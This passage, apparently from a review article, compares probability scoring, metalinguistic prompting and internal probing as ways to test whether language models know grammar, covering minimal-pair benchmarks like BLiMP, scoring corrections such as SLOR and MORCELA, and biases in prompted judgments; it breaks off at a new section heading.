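# Performance and competence in language models: prompting, probability scoring and internal probing compared

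## What does it mean for a language model to know a language?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of writing by having it predict, over and over, what comes next; the chatbots now in wide use are language models with further training on top. Large models hardly ever make grammatical mistakes. Fluent output does not show that a model has learned the grammar of English, however. As Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out, a program that had memorised enough patterns could in principle write just as correctly. Researchers therefore use more pointed tests, and a single pair of sentences is enough to illustrate the main ones:

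- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- \*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

In probability scoring, the researcher gives the model the words *The keys to the cabinet* and compares the probabilities it assigns to *are* and *is* as the next word. The model passes if *are* has the higher probability. In metalinguistic prompting, the researcher asks the model a question, for instance which of two numbered sentences, one with *are* and one with *is*, is better English. Internal probing examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence, and needs no answer from the model. The researcher records the activations for many good and bad sentences, trains a simple classifier (the probe) to tell the two groups apart, and checks whether the probe also sorts sentences that were not in its training set.

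The three tests often disagree about whether a model knows a grammatical pattern. A model can give *are* the higher probability and still answer that the sentence with *is* is better. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) observe that the results need not match, because a prompt tests both whether the model has learned the pattern and whether it can report on a sentence. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) applied all three methods to six Llama and Qwen models that are small by present standards. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the prompts 56.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, with probability scoring in between.

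### From tokens to activations

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, splits *linguistics* into *ling*, *u* and *istics*. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It is trained on text in which no one has labeled the subjects or verbs. At the start of training, its predictions are no better than chance. The training procedure compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error it would make in the same context.

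Probabilities for single tokens also give a probability for a whole string. For tokens w₁ to wₙ it is the product

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". Such products are tiny, so researchers usually report the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The two sentences about the keys share their first five words, and the factors for those words cancel when one compares the strings. What remains is the probability of the verb and of the words that follow it.

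The model turns its input into these probabilities through a series of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer, in which each layer computes a new vector, or list of numbers, for every token. It computes this vector from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the ones before it. These vectors are called activations or hidden states. A mechanism called self-attention combines them by giving each earlier token a weight, so a model predicting the verb can draw heavily on *keys* and only a little on *cabinet*. GPT-3 has 96 layers and computes the next-token probabilities from the output of the last one.

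A probe can take its input from any layer, while prompting and probability scoring both use the model's final output. A model's answer to a prompt, such as *1* or *2*, is also a next-token prediction, made after a longer text that contains a question.

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it responds to a question by continuing the text, which may or may not answer the question. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat model, has been trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. In tests by He and colleagues, the chat versions of their models did significantly better than the base versions on prompts about grammatical form, but the probe scores differed little.

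### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible, probable

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, but researchers nearly always compare two sentences, because probability depends on much besides grammar. Grammaticality, which is conformity to the rules of a language, is distinct from plausibility, which is whether the thing described makes sense or is likely to happen. The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrated the difference in 1957 with the sentence *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*. Both it and its reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*, are nonsense, but any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical.

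Chomsky drew a second conclusion from the pair. Presumably neither string had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from the language, and grammaticality could not be a matter of statistics. Liberman, in Language Log's *Furious sleeping continues* (2023), quotes the passage and replies that researchers refuted the claim about statistical models in the late 1990s, with old-fashioned methods. A model that generalises at all beyond exact word sequences can tell the two strings apart. (The original sentence has since appeared online so often that a fair test would need a new one.)

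Probability and grammaticality are different. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give an example from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which assigned a lower probability to the grammatical *The moons emerge* than to the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*. People usually write about one moon, and here that outweighed the verb error.

Acceptability is how good a sentence seems to a speaker. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, follow the usual convention in linguistics, in which a formal grammar determines which sentences are grammatical and native speakers' intuitions determine which are acceptable. Linguists can collect only acceptability judgments directly, and they infer grammaticality from them. That inference can be wrong, because a speaker may reject a grammatical sentence that is odd or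 hard to follow.

A minimal pair can control for these other influences. Its two sentences differ in one small respect that makes one acceptable and the other not. Because they share nearly the same words and intended meaning, a difference in probability is more likely to come from the grammar. The pair about the keys can also expose a model that has merely learned to match each verb to the nearest noun. An English verb agrees with the head of its subject, here *keys*, even when another noun is closer. Researchers call *cabinet* an attractor, a noun of the wrong number placed where it could mislead, and a model that relied on the nearest noun would give *is* the higher probability.

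Millière recounts the 2016 study by Tal Linzen and colleagues that made this a standard test. They took present-tense sentences from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities that an older, pre-Transformer language model gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. Its error rate was 6.78%, but it did much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors. BERT, an early Transformer, later performed almost perfectly on the task, with no noticeable effect from additional attractors. Gulordava and colleagues (2018) worried that the older type of model might be getting help from meaning, since keys are more often on tables than cabinets are. They replaced the content words of their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, producing nonsense like the colorless green ideas. Accuracy fell only slightly, which is fairly good evidence that the models had learned something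 about agreement beyond which words tend to occur together.

### Competence and performance

The usual vocabulary for discussing what it means to know a language comes from Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), which distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance depends on competence, but also on memory, attention and slips. One of Chomsky's examples, slightly shortened, is *The man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend*. Most readers get lost at the three verbs in a row, but the sentence is grammatical. English allows a relative clause after a noun, as in *the man who the boy pointed out*, even when the noun is already inside another relative clause. With a pencil and a minute, a reader can work out that the students recognized a boy, the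 boy pointed out a man, and the man is my friend.

For Chomsky, the sentence is high in grammaticality but low in acceptability, because memory is limited and the reader has to keep two unfinished phrases open while dealing with a third. A linguist would be wrong to conclude from the failure that speakers do not know the rule for relative clauses.

Two more of his remarks apply to any test. Speakers' reports about their own knowledge may be wrong, so a grammar should describe what they know rather than what they say about it. Linguistics also has few reliable procedures for measuring that knowledge, and a proposed test must give the right results in clear cases before anyone relies on it in doubtful ones.

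Scholars disagree about whether the distinction carries over to language models. In people, many of the factors that hide competence are temporary, and an experimenter can remove them by allowing more time or a quieter room. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that models have nothing comparable, so that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy, who quote him, take his reasoning to be that a model always computes the same probabilities from the same context and that extra time doesn't help it. Chaz Firestone and Andrew Lampinen argue instead that test conditions can affect machines as well as people, and that fair comparisons have to control for them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, gives the example of a base model that may be unable to answer in the format a test requires but still gives the correct completion the higher probability.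 Some errors also disappear when the prompt includes worked examples or when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is some evidence against Katzir's view.

Millière accepts that poor methods can understate what a model can do, but he doubts that this is what Chomsky meant by the distinction between competence and performance. He sees a closer parallel in a model that has a mechanism for the right computation but doesn't always show it in the output, because another mechanism competes with it. Researchers who apply the distinction to models disagree about where competence lies. Hu and Levy suggest that it lies in the string probabilities, while He and colleagues suggest the activations. Whether models can teach linguists anything about *human* competence is a separate question, since a model might follow the rules of English by means quite unlike a speaker's.

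### The test sentences

Studies on all sides of this argument draw on the same few collections of sentences. The standard one is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built from templates. A program filled the templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000, producing 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs that cover 12 broad phenomena. Some pairs test word forms, as in *These casseroles disgust Kayla* and \**These casseroles disgusts Kayla*. Others test subtler rules. *Ever* needs a negative or similar context, so *The truck has clearly tipped over* is acceptable and \**The truck has ever tipped over* is not. Similarly, *disturb* can take a person as its object, but *boast* cannot. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%.

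To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. The majority verdict matched the label 96.4% of the time. Individual verdicts matched it 88.6% of the time, which the paper uses as its human baseline. GPT-2, the best model tested in 2019, scored 81.5%.

Templates occasionally yield sentences like *Sam ran around some glaciers*, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the benchmark for implausible meanings and low structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had already answered the first complaint by arguing that both members of a pair are equally odd, so a difference between them should still reflect the grammar. The second complaint is more serious, because a thousand pairs built from one template may test little more than one pattern. Their own results give reason for this concern. The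 verb must lack its usual object after *what*, as in *Brett knew what many waiters find*, but must have one after *that*. The models of 2019 more or less succeeded when the bad sentence had an object it should have lacked, and failed when the object was wrongly missing, as in \**Brett knew that many waiters find*. A model with a general rule ought to manage both, so high accuracy on one set is weak evidence that a model knows the rule the set illustrates.

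Four other collections recur:

- SyntaxGym grew out of 34 test suites by Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, most of which compare probabilities at one critical point across four versions of a sentence.
- COMPS, by Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tests meaning instead of grammar, with 49,280 pairs such as *A robin can fly* and *A penguin can fly*.
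- The *Linguistic Inquiry* pairs come from Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, who drew examples at random from that journal and collected judgments on them in formal experiments.
- CoLA, the 2018 corpus by Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, contains 10,657 single sentences from the linguistics literature with the label acceptable or unacceptable, which suits a yes/no judgment better than a raw probability, since a lone sentence's probability gives no verdict without some further adjustment.

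## What do string probabilities reveal about grammar?

A researcher scores a sentence by feeding it to the model and adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. These are negative, and a sum closer to zero means a more likely sentence. Suppose a model gives *are* a probability of 6% and *is* 2% after *The keys to the cabinet*. The natural logarithms are −2.8 and −3.9. If the other words add −28 to each sum, the totals are −30.8 and −31.9, and the model passes because the grammatical sentence scores higher. Since e to the power 1.1 is about 3, the gap of 1.1 means that the grammatical sentence is about three times as likely as the ungrammatical one.

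The first token in a string has no earlier tokens to condition its probability on. Many models begin every text with a special marker, so researchers score the first token given that marker. The open Pythia models had no such marker in training, so *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) leaves the first token out of the sum for those models.

BERT and other masked models need a different procedure because they learn to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so they don't compute the probability of a token given only what precedes it. Julian Salazar and colleagues describe the usual substitute in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). They make one copy of the sentence for each token, hide that token in it, record the log probability the model gives the hidden token, and add up the results. *Testing the limits of natural language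 models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that this sum, called the pseudo-log-likelihood, does not correspond to a true probability distribution but does correlate with human acceptability judgments.

Scoring a sentence by hiding one token at a time can also go wrong on rare words. BERT's tokenizer splits *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir*, and each piece is easy to predict from the other two, so the word gets a much higher score than it should. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) fixed this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The change raised four models' BLiMP scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points.

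### Messages and errors

For years researchers justified the use of minimal pairs only informally, on the grounds that whatever the two sentences share should cancel. In their 2025 paper Hu and colleagues turned this into a derivation. They picture a writer who starts with a message m and puts it into words, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is the total over all the ways it could have come about:

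P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m).

The factors, from right to left, are how likely a writer is to want to express m, how likely the writer is to get the grammar right or wrong, and how likely s is to result.

A few assumptions make the sum manageable. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording. (A message includes the choice of phrasing, so *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* count as two messages.) Errors are rare, their probability ε hardly varies between messages, and an error can take any of K forms. Finally, no much more common message is only one error away.

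For a grammatical sentence s with message m, nearly all the probability then comes from writers who meant m and got it right:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m) ≈ P(m).

For an ungrammatical string s′ one error away, it comes from writers who meant m and made that particular mistake:

P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) × P(m).

Dividing one by the other removes P(m), and the ratio is about K/ε.

Suppose one sentence in a hundred contains an error (ε = 0.01), which takes one of ten equally likely forms (K = 10). If both strings in a pair express the same message, the grammatical one is about 10/0.01 = 1,000 times as likely as the ungrammatical one, whether the message is common or has never been written before. If the messages differ, the ungrammatical string can be more likely. When its message is 10,000 times as likely as the grammatical string's, the ungrammatical string is about ten times as likely.

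This explains why GPT-2 gave \**The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*. The ungrammatical string is one error away from both *The moons emerge* and *The moon emerges*, and most of its probability presumably comes from the latter, which is a far more common message on Earth. So although \**The moon emerge* and *The moons emerge* differ by only one letter, they don't share a message in the sense the derivation requires. Hu and colleagues scored all eight strings that combine *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. The three grammatical strings were more probable on average, but strings with a single moon also tended to be more probable, whether or not they were grammatical. They expect a similar problem with *Cordelia went to the store herself* and \**He went to the store herself*, because people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about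 anyone called Cordelia.

The error rate in the formula measures how often writers make errors, and some errors are much more common than others. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, discuss \**The key to the cabinets are on the table*, a common error because a plural noun comes right before the verb. A model that had learned perfectly how people write would give this string a higher probability than an equally ungrammatical one that nobody writes. A small difference in probability between this string and its grammatical version may therefore accurately reflect how people write, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model's grasp of grammar is weak.

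### Testing the framework

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the far larger Llama-3-70B for the English pairs, and a GPT-2 and a smaller Llama 3 trained on Chinese text for the Chinese pairs.

If the probability of both sentences in a pair comes mostly from their shared message, their scores should be correlated across pairs. They were strongly correlated in both languages. The correlation should also weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning, and it generally did. The researchers estimated this difference with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. This is a weak test, because paired sentences share most of their words as well as their message, so a model sensitive only to words would probably show much the same correlation.

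The prediction about human judgments is less likely to hold by chance. The drop in probability from the good sentence in a pair to the bad one should correlate with the drop in people's ratings. People had rated each sentence alone on a seven-point scale, using the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences for English and 213 pairs based on a syntax textbook for Chinese. The drops correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation was weaker for pairs whose sentences were less alike in meaning, as the framework implies, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

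The remaining prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs are broken up and all the sentences are pooled, because their messages then differ freely. The usual measure of separation is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots correct acceptances against false ones as a cut-off moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence outscores a randomly drawn ungrammatical one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Accuracy on minimal pairs uses the same comparison, but only between the two sentences in each pair.

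To give probability a fair chance, Hu and colleagues also tried four adjusted scores. The best known is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / n.

Here n is the number of tokens and Pᵤ(s), the unigram probability, is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, regardless of order or context. The score is an average, over the sentence, of how much likelier each token is in its context than in general. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) illustrates the purpose of the subtraction with two equally fluent sentences, one about France and one about Tuvalu. If *Tuvalu* is a thousand times rarer than *France* in text, and also a thousand times less likely at that point in the sentence, the subtraction gives both sentences the same score.

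None of the five scores achieved an AUC above 0.75, though SLOR and average log probability did best. Yet the same models chose correctly in about 80% of the minimal pairs. Wang and colleagues found a wider gap in Dutch. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, gave the grammatical sentence the higher average log probability in 86% of pairs, but its AUC was 0.63 when the same sentences were taken individually. On a Russian collection of single sentences, all four models they tested had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.47, slightly worse than chance. This result is still consistent with the framework, since the ungrammatical sentences in a collection may happen to express likelier messages.

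### Two objections

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Roni Katzir (2023) objects to the whole approach. Human speakers can tell that some sentences are unlikely but correct and others likely but incorrect, whereas he argues that language models can judge a sentence only by how likely it is. He gave GPT-4 the opening *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday* and asked whether *are* or *destroys* was the better next word. Only *destroys* is grammatical, because the subject, *duck*, is singular. GPT-4 chose *are*, and its explanation was that *destroys* would introduce a violent action that didn't fit the rest.

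The example shows less than it seems to because it compares one of the most common verbs in English with a startling one, so the messages differ as well as the grammar. A matched test would compare *is* with *are*, or *destroys* with *destroy*. Katzir also got his result by asking GPT-4 a question, so it doesn't show what probabilities the model assigned to the two words.

He is right that likelihood and grammaticality are different things, and Hu and colleagues start from that distinction. They claim only that grammar is one of the influences on probability and that a good pair isolates it. Under the right conditions, probability can therefore be informative about grammaticality.

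Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to the need for sentence pairs. They argue that if probability reveals grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) looked for such a threshold in scores that other researchers had published for two versions of GPT-3. The best threshold sorted 60% of the sentences correctly for one version and 58% for the other, a little better than guessing. People can judge a sentence on its own, so Leivada and colleagues think a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from people.

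No language model, however good its grammar, could meet the demand for a raw probability threshold that separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so only a finite number of strings can reach any cut-off above zero, such as at most a million for a cut-off of one in a million. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences because it has no longest one, so all but a finite number must fall below any such cut-off. They must also fall below any given ungrammatical string, since these models give every string some probability. Hu and colleagues make this argument and add that, among sentences of ordinary length, differences between the messages conveyed cause much of the overlap in probability between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. Chomsky expected this overlap in 1957, writing that if one ranked strings of a given length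 by their statistical closeness to English, one would find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

The reply rebuts an argument against the models but isn't evidence that they have a grammar. A model with no grammar would also fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so the positive evidence has to come from the pairs. Leivada and colleagues are also right that comparing two strings can't settle whether a particular sentence is grammatical. The comparison can only rank the sentence against a partner whose status a linguist already knows.

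Hu and colleagues leave open why so many ungrammatical strings outscore grammatical ones, even though models almost always write grammatical sentences. Their framework suggests an answer. With ε at 0.01, all ungrammatical strings together receive about 1% of the probability, so a model that picks its words according to those probabilities will seldom produce one. But that 1% is easily enough for a short, commonplace string with a mistake in it to outrank an elaborate grammatical sentence.

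### Length and word frequency

Every additional token multiplies a string's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. This matters little when the two sentences being compared are the same length. For other comparisons, researchers use several corrections, and the main ones are listed below. Here p is the log probability of the sentence, u is its unigram log probability and n is its length in tokens.

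| Score | Formula | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | p | nothing |
| Mean log probability | p / n | length |
| PenLP | p / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8 | length, less strongly |
| SLOR | (p − u) / n | length and word frequency |
| MORCELA | (p − βu + γ) / n | length and word frequency, with fitted weights |

*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide et al., 2024) uses the first three. MORCELA comes from Tjuatja and colleagues, who suspected that SLOR's fixed correction did not suit every model. For each model, they estimated the weights β and γ from human ratings of 1,450 *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. The best β was below 1 and the best γ above 0 for every model, which means that SLOR overcorrects for both frequency and length.

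For the two largest Pythia models, the fitted weights raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR and up to 0.33 over raw log probability. Two random halves of the human ratings correlated at 0.86, which is a reasonable ceiling. The larger models also needed less adjustment for frequency, because they were better at predicting rare words from context. A study that applies SLOR to models of several sizes will therefore tend to underrate the large ones most.

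Word frequency has little effect on accuracy in minimal-pair tests. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, regenerated all 67 sets of BLiMP with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Words in the rarest band occur roughly once in every 6 million to 60 million words of text. In seven base models, sentence probability fell steadily as the words became rarer. Accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest band than with the most common, because most of the drop in probability was shared by both sentences in a pair.

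The same experiment weakens the rival explanation that the models succeed merely because the good sentences contain more familiar combinations of words. White and Arase extracted combinations such as a verb with its object and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. The corpus lacked 9.3% of the combinations in the original BLiMP and 86.3% of those in the rarest band. Average accuracy fell only from 79.7% on the original to 76.0% on the rarest band, so familiar combinations help, but the models did nearly as well without most of them.

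Accuracy fell much more than average for some kinds of pair, including by 14 points in one set about passives. To prefer *Splicers weren't readjusted* to \**Splicers weren't flounced*, a reader or a model has to know that *flounce* does not normally take an object. Adjusting the score cannot supply that knowledge, so a lower score in these sets may show a real gap in what the model knows. Problems with the sentences also explain some of the decline. Three native speakers judged a sample from the sets in which the models did worse. They could not decide on about a third of the rarest items, and on the rest their agreement with the intended answer fell to 87.7%, from 97.7% for common words.

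Rare words even raised the models' accuracy on agreement by about 9 points when a distracting noun stood in a relative clause between subject and verb, apparently because common words formed more misleading combinations.

### Plausibility, tokenization and loose pairs

Plausibility can affect a sentence's probability as much as grammar does. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared pairs of grammatical sentences. Three base models with 7 billion parameters gave sentences about possible events, such as *The teacher bought the laptop*, higher probability than sentences about impossible ones, such as *The laptop bought the teacher*, in 93% to 97% of cases. When the second event was only less likely, as in *The nanny tutored the boy* and *The boy tutored the nanny*, the first sentence still got the higher probability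 in 71% to 82% of cases. This makes probabilities useful for measuring a model's knowledge of the world but complicates their use as a test of grammar. A model that has learned a grammatical rule can still fail a pair in which the ungrammatical sentence describes the more plausible event.

Where the probability is measured also matters. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used sentences such as *The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail*, which makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. They compared its probability after a sentence about the costume with its probability after one that called a girl cute. The models gave the critical word, here *beak*, a higher probability after the supporting context in 90% to 99% of items, but they gave the whole sentence a higher probability in only 76% to 84%. Once *beak* had appeared, the models predicted the yellow tail fairly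 well in either context. Summing over all the tokens can thus weaken a contrast that is clear at one word, which is a reason to score the critical word alone when the design permits it.

Tokenization adds a bias unrelated to language. A tokenizer may keep one word whole and split another, equally common word in two. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect by comparing pieces of text that narrowly made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with pieces that narrowly missed. An algorithm ranks the candidates and keeps the top ones, up to an arbitrary number such as 32,000. Candidates near the cut-off should be much alike, so a sudden difference there in how well the model predicts them can be attributed to tokenization.

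Lesci and colleagues found that, in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, a piece of text was up to 17 times more likely when it had its own token. The factor was about 2.7 at 850 million parameters. They also proved that it would be 1 in a perfect model.

These factors are small compared with the 1,000 in the worked example, but real margins are often much narrower. On the original BLiMP, the base models that White and Arase tested had an average gap of 3.53 in log probability, or a factor of about 34. With margins of that size, arbitrary differences in tokenization could decide a fair number of close pairs, at least in small models.

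All of these problems are worse when the two sentences in a pair differ in more than the grammatical point being tested. In one pair from the *Linguistic Inquiry* collection, the good sentence begins *The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck*, and the bad one is \**The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence*. These sentences mean different things, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects their content rather than their grammar. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter or so of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling before they compared models with people. They warn that studies with loosely controlled pairs risk underestimating models' grammatical knowledge. Such studies can also overestimate it if the grammatical sentences in a collection happen to be more commonplace.

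### Instruction tuning

The derivation assumes that a model's probabilities approximate those of ordinary text. Base models are trained to do this, but instruction tuning changes the probabilities to favour helpful answers in a conversation. Kauf and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three models on three sets of plausibility pairs. Tuning lowered accuracy in five of the nine comparisons, left it unchanged in three and raised it in one. The largest loss was nine points, for Mistral on pairs like the one about the nanny.

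White and Arase tested grammar in more recent models and found one much larger drop. The average accuracy of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 across the three frequency bands fell from 77.4% for the base model to 58.9% after tuning. White and Arase conclude that tuning consistently lowers accuracy, but Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 76.6% to 75.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B rose from 75.3% to 76.4%.

The tuned Gemma still scored 88.3% when the researchers asked it about the sentences instead, so it had not lost its knowledge of grammar. A likelier explanation is that a sentence with no conversation around it is now an unusual input, and the sentence's probability reflects that more than its grammar. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points to a related weakness with sentences unlike a model's usual style. White and Arase added some context by putting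 the words *The following sentence is grammatically acceptable* in front of each sentence and scoring the whole text. The tuned Gemma recovered to 66.2%, and the base models' average rose from 76.8% to 79.7%.

Researchers who rely on string probabilities often avoid the problem by testing only base models, as Wang and colleagues did. This keeps the method sound but limits which models they can test, because the strongest commercial models are generally available only in tuned form. Kauf and colleagues also noted in 2024 that access to newer models' probabilities was becoming restricted.

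## What is measured when a model is asked to judge a sentence?

Prompting is the only one of the three methods that works on nearly every model. Most commercial developers hide the probabilities their models compute, so *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested only open models. Developers can also withdraw access abruptly. OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's 2023 paper.

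Some researchers don't consider prompting an inferior method. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, compare language models to a new kind of organism and prompting to behavioural science. A behavioural test still has to separate the ability being studied from everything else the task requires, which is a lot when the task is to answer a question about a sentence.

A question that asks a model to judge a sentence is metalinguistic because, as Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) explain in *Speaking of Language*, it is about language rather than the outside world. Researchers use four main designs.

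| Design | What the prompt requests | What the model needs besides the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judgment | a verdict on one sentence | a meaning for "acceptable", a standard for how bad is too bad, a link from the verdict to *yes* or *no* |
| Rating | a score for one sentence | the same, plus steady use of the scale |
| Forced choice | the better of two sentences | a meaning for "better", a comparison of two sentences in the prompt, a link from the winner to its label |
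| Linguistic analysis | a tree diagram, a rule or a description | technical terms, notation and usually several steps of reasoning |

In one of Hu and Levy's yes/no prompts, the question is whether *Every child have studied* is "a good sentence of English". To answer correctly, a model has to interpret "good" as meaning grammatical, rather than stylish or true. It also has to judge the sentence's form, even though the meaning is clear and a helpful reader would normally overlook the mistake. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models often start by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, and so lose the feature they are supposed to judge. A paraphrase of *Every child have studied*, for example, is likely to contain *has*. Finally, the model has to give its verdict in the required word. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps.

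Ratings allow for degrees of acceptability, but they are useful only if they are stable. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) had four Llama and Qwen chat models rate conditional (*if*) sentences five times each. It measured stability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the sentences rather than from chance differences between runs. For the smallest Llama's acceptability ratings, when the prompt had no examples, the correlation was 0.75. That is fairly good, although stable ratings can still be wrong.

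### Reading the answer

A researcher can compare the probabilities of the possible answer tokens or let the model write a reply and read that. Suppose a model's likeliest opening words are *The* at 50%, *Yes* at 20% and *No* at 10%. A researcher who compares only *Yes* with *No* will record a yes. But a written reply will probably open with *The*, and may be *The sentence is not acceptable*.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often six chat models' written answers differed from the answers indicated by their first-token probabilities. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the two differed in 9% to 15% of cases for three Mistral models and in 13% to 51% for three Llama 2 models. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first-token probabilities. On survey questions, which the models often declined to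 answer, the mismatch reached 66%.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can fail to show a model's choice. The most likely first token may not be one of the options, as when a reply opens with *I believe*. It may also look like an option but mean something else, as in *A possible answer could be C*, where *A* is an article. The paper's remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as *my answer is*, so that the choice should come next. This raised the average accuracy of eight models across 14 benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Song and colleagues added the same words to their grammar prompts for this reason. *Look at the Text* (2024) recommends reading the written answers instead, because they changed less when the researchers altered the prompts.

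These mismatches occurred on mostly multiple-choice questions about facts and opinions. They are probably rarer in yes/no judgments of grammar, because a model told to answer in one word usually does. In Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 99.4% of about 153,000 replies to yes/no questions were just *yes* or *no*.

Recent models sometimes reason before answering even when the prompt asks only for an answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) examined replies to such prompts on two sets of mathematics problems. Replies that contained reasoning came within 8 points of the accuracy the model reached when prompted to reason step by step, and replies without reasoning came within 6 points of its accuracy when it had to answer at once. Written answers and token probabilities may therefore differ partly because the model reasoned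 before writing some of its answers.

A clear advantage of the token readout is that it shows how strongly a model favours an answer. A researcher without access to probabilities can estimate this by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, but that takes more computation. The corrections for bias described below work best when the strength of the model's preference is known.

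### Order bias

In a forced choice, a model may favour a label or position regardless of the sentences. Ide and colleagues, in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, randomly labelled the sentences in each BLiMP pair A and B, so A was right about half the time and a bias towards one label would not favour the right answers. Mixtral, one of their base models, chose A 70.1% of the time, and this bias produced nearly all its mistakes. Its accuracy was 76.5%, and together the two figures imply that about 22 of its 23.5 percentage points of error came from choosing A when the answer was B.

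Song and colleagues remove it by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging. For a sentence S, the score is

½ × [(log P("1") − log P("2") when S is number 1) + (log P("2") − log P("1") when S is number 2)].

Each half measures the preference for S in one order. Suppose the preference is +1.5 when S comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The average is +0.5, so the model favours S overall. We can split each preference into a part d that depends on the sentences and a bonus b for the label *1*. Then d + b = 1.5 and d − b = −0.5, so d = 0.5 and b = 1. The bonus is twice as large as the preference between the sentences, so a single question with S in second place would give the wrong answer. Averaging removes the bonus only if it is the same in both orders.

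A researcher who has only the model's written answers can still present the two sentences in both orders. But if the model answers *1* both times, the researcher can't tell from those answers which sentence it favoured.

### Leaning towards yes or no

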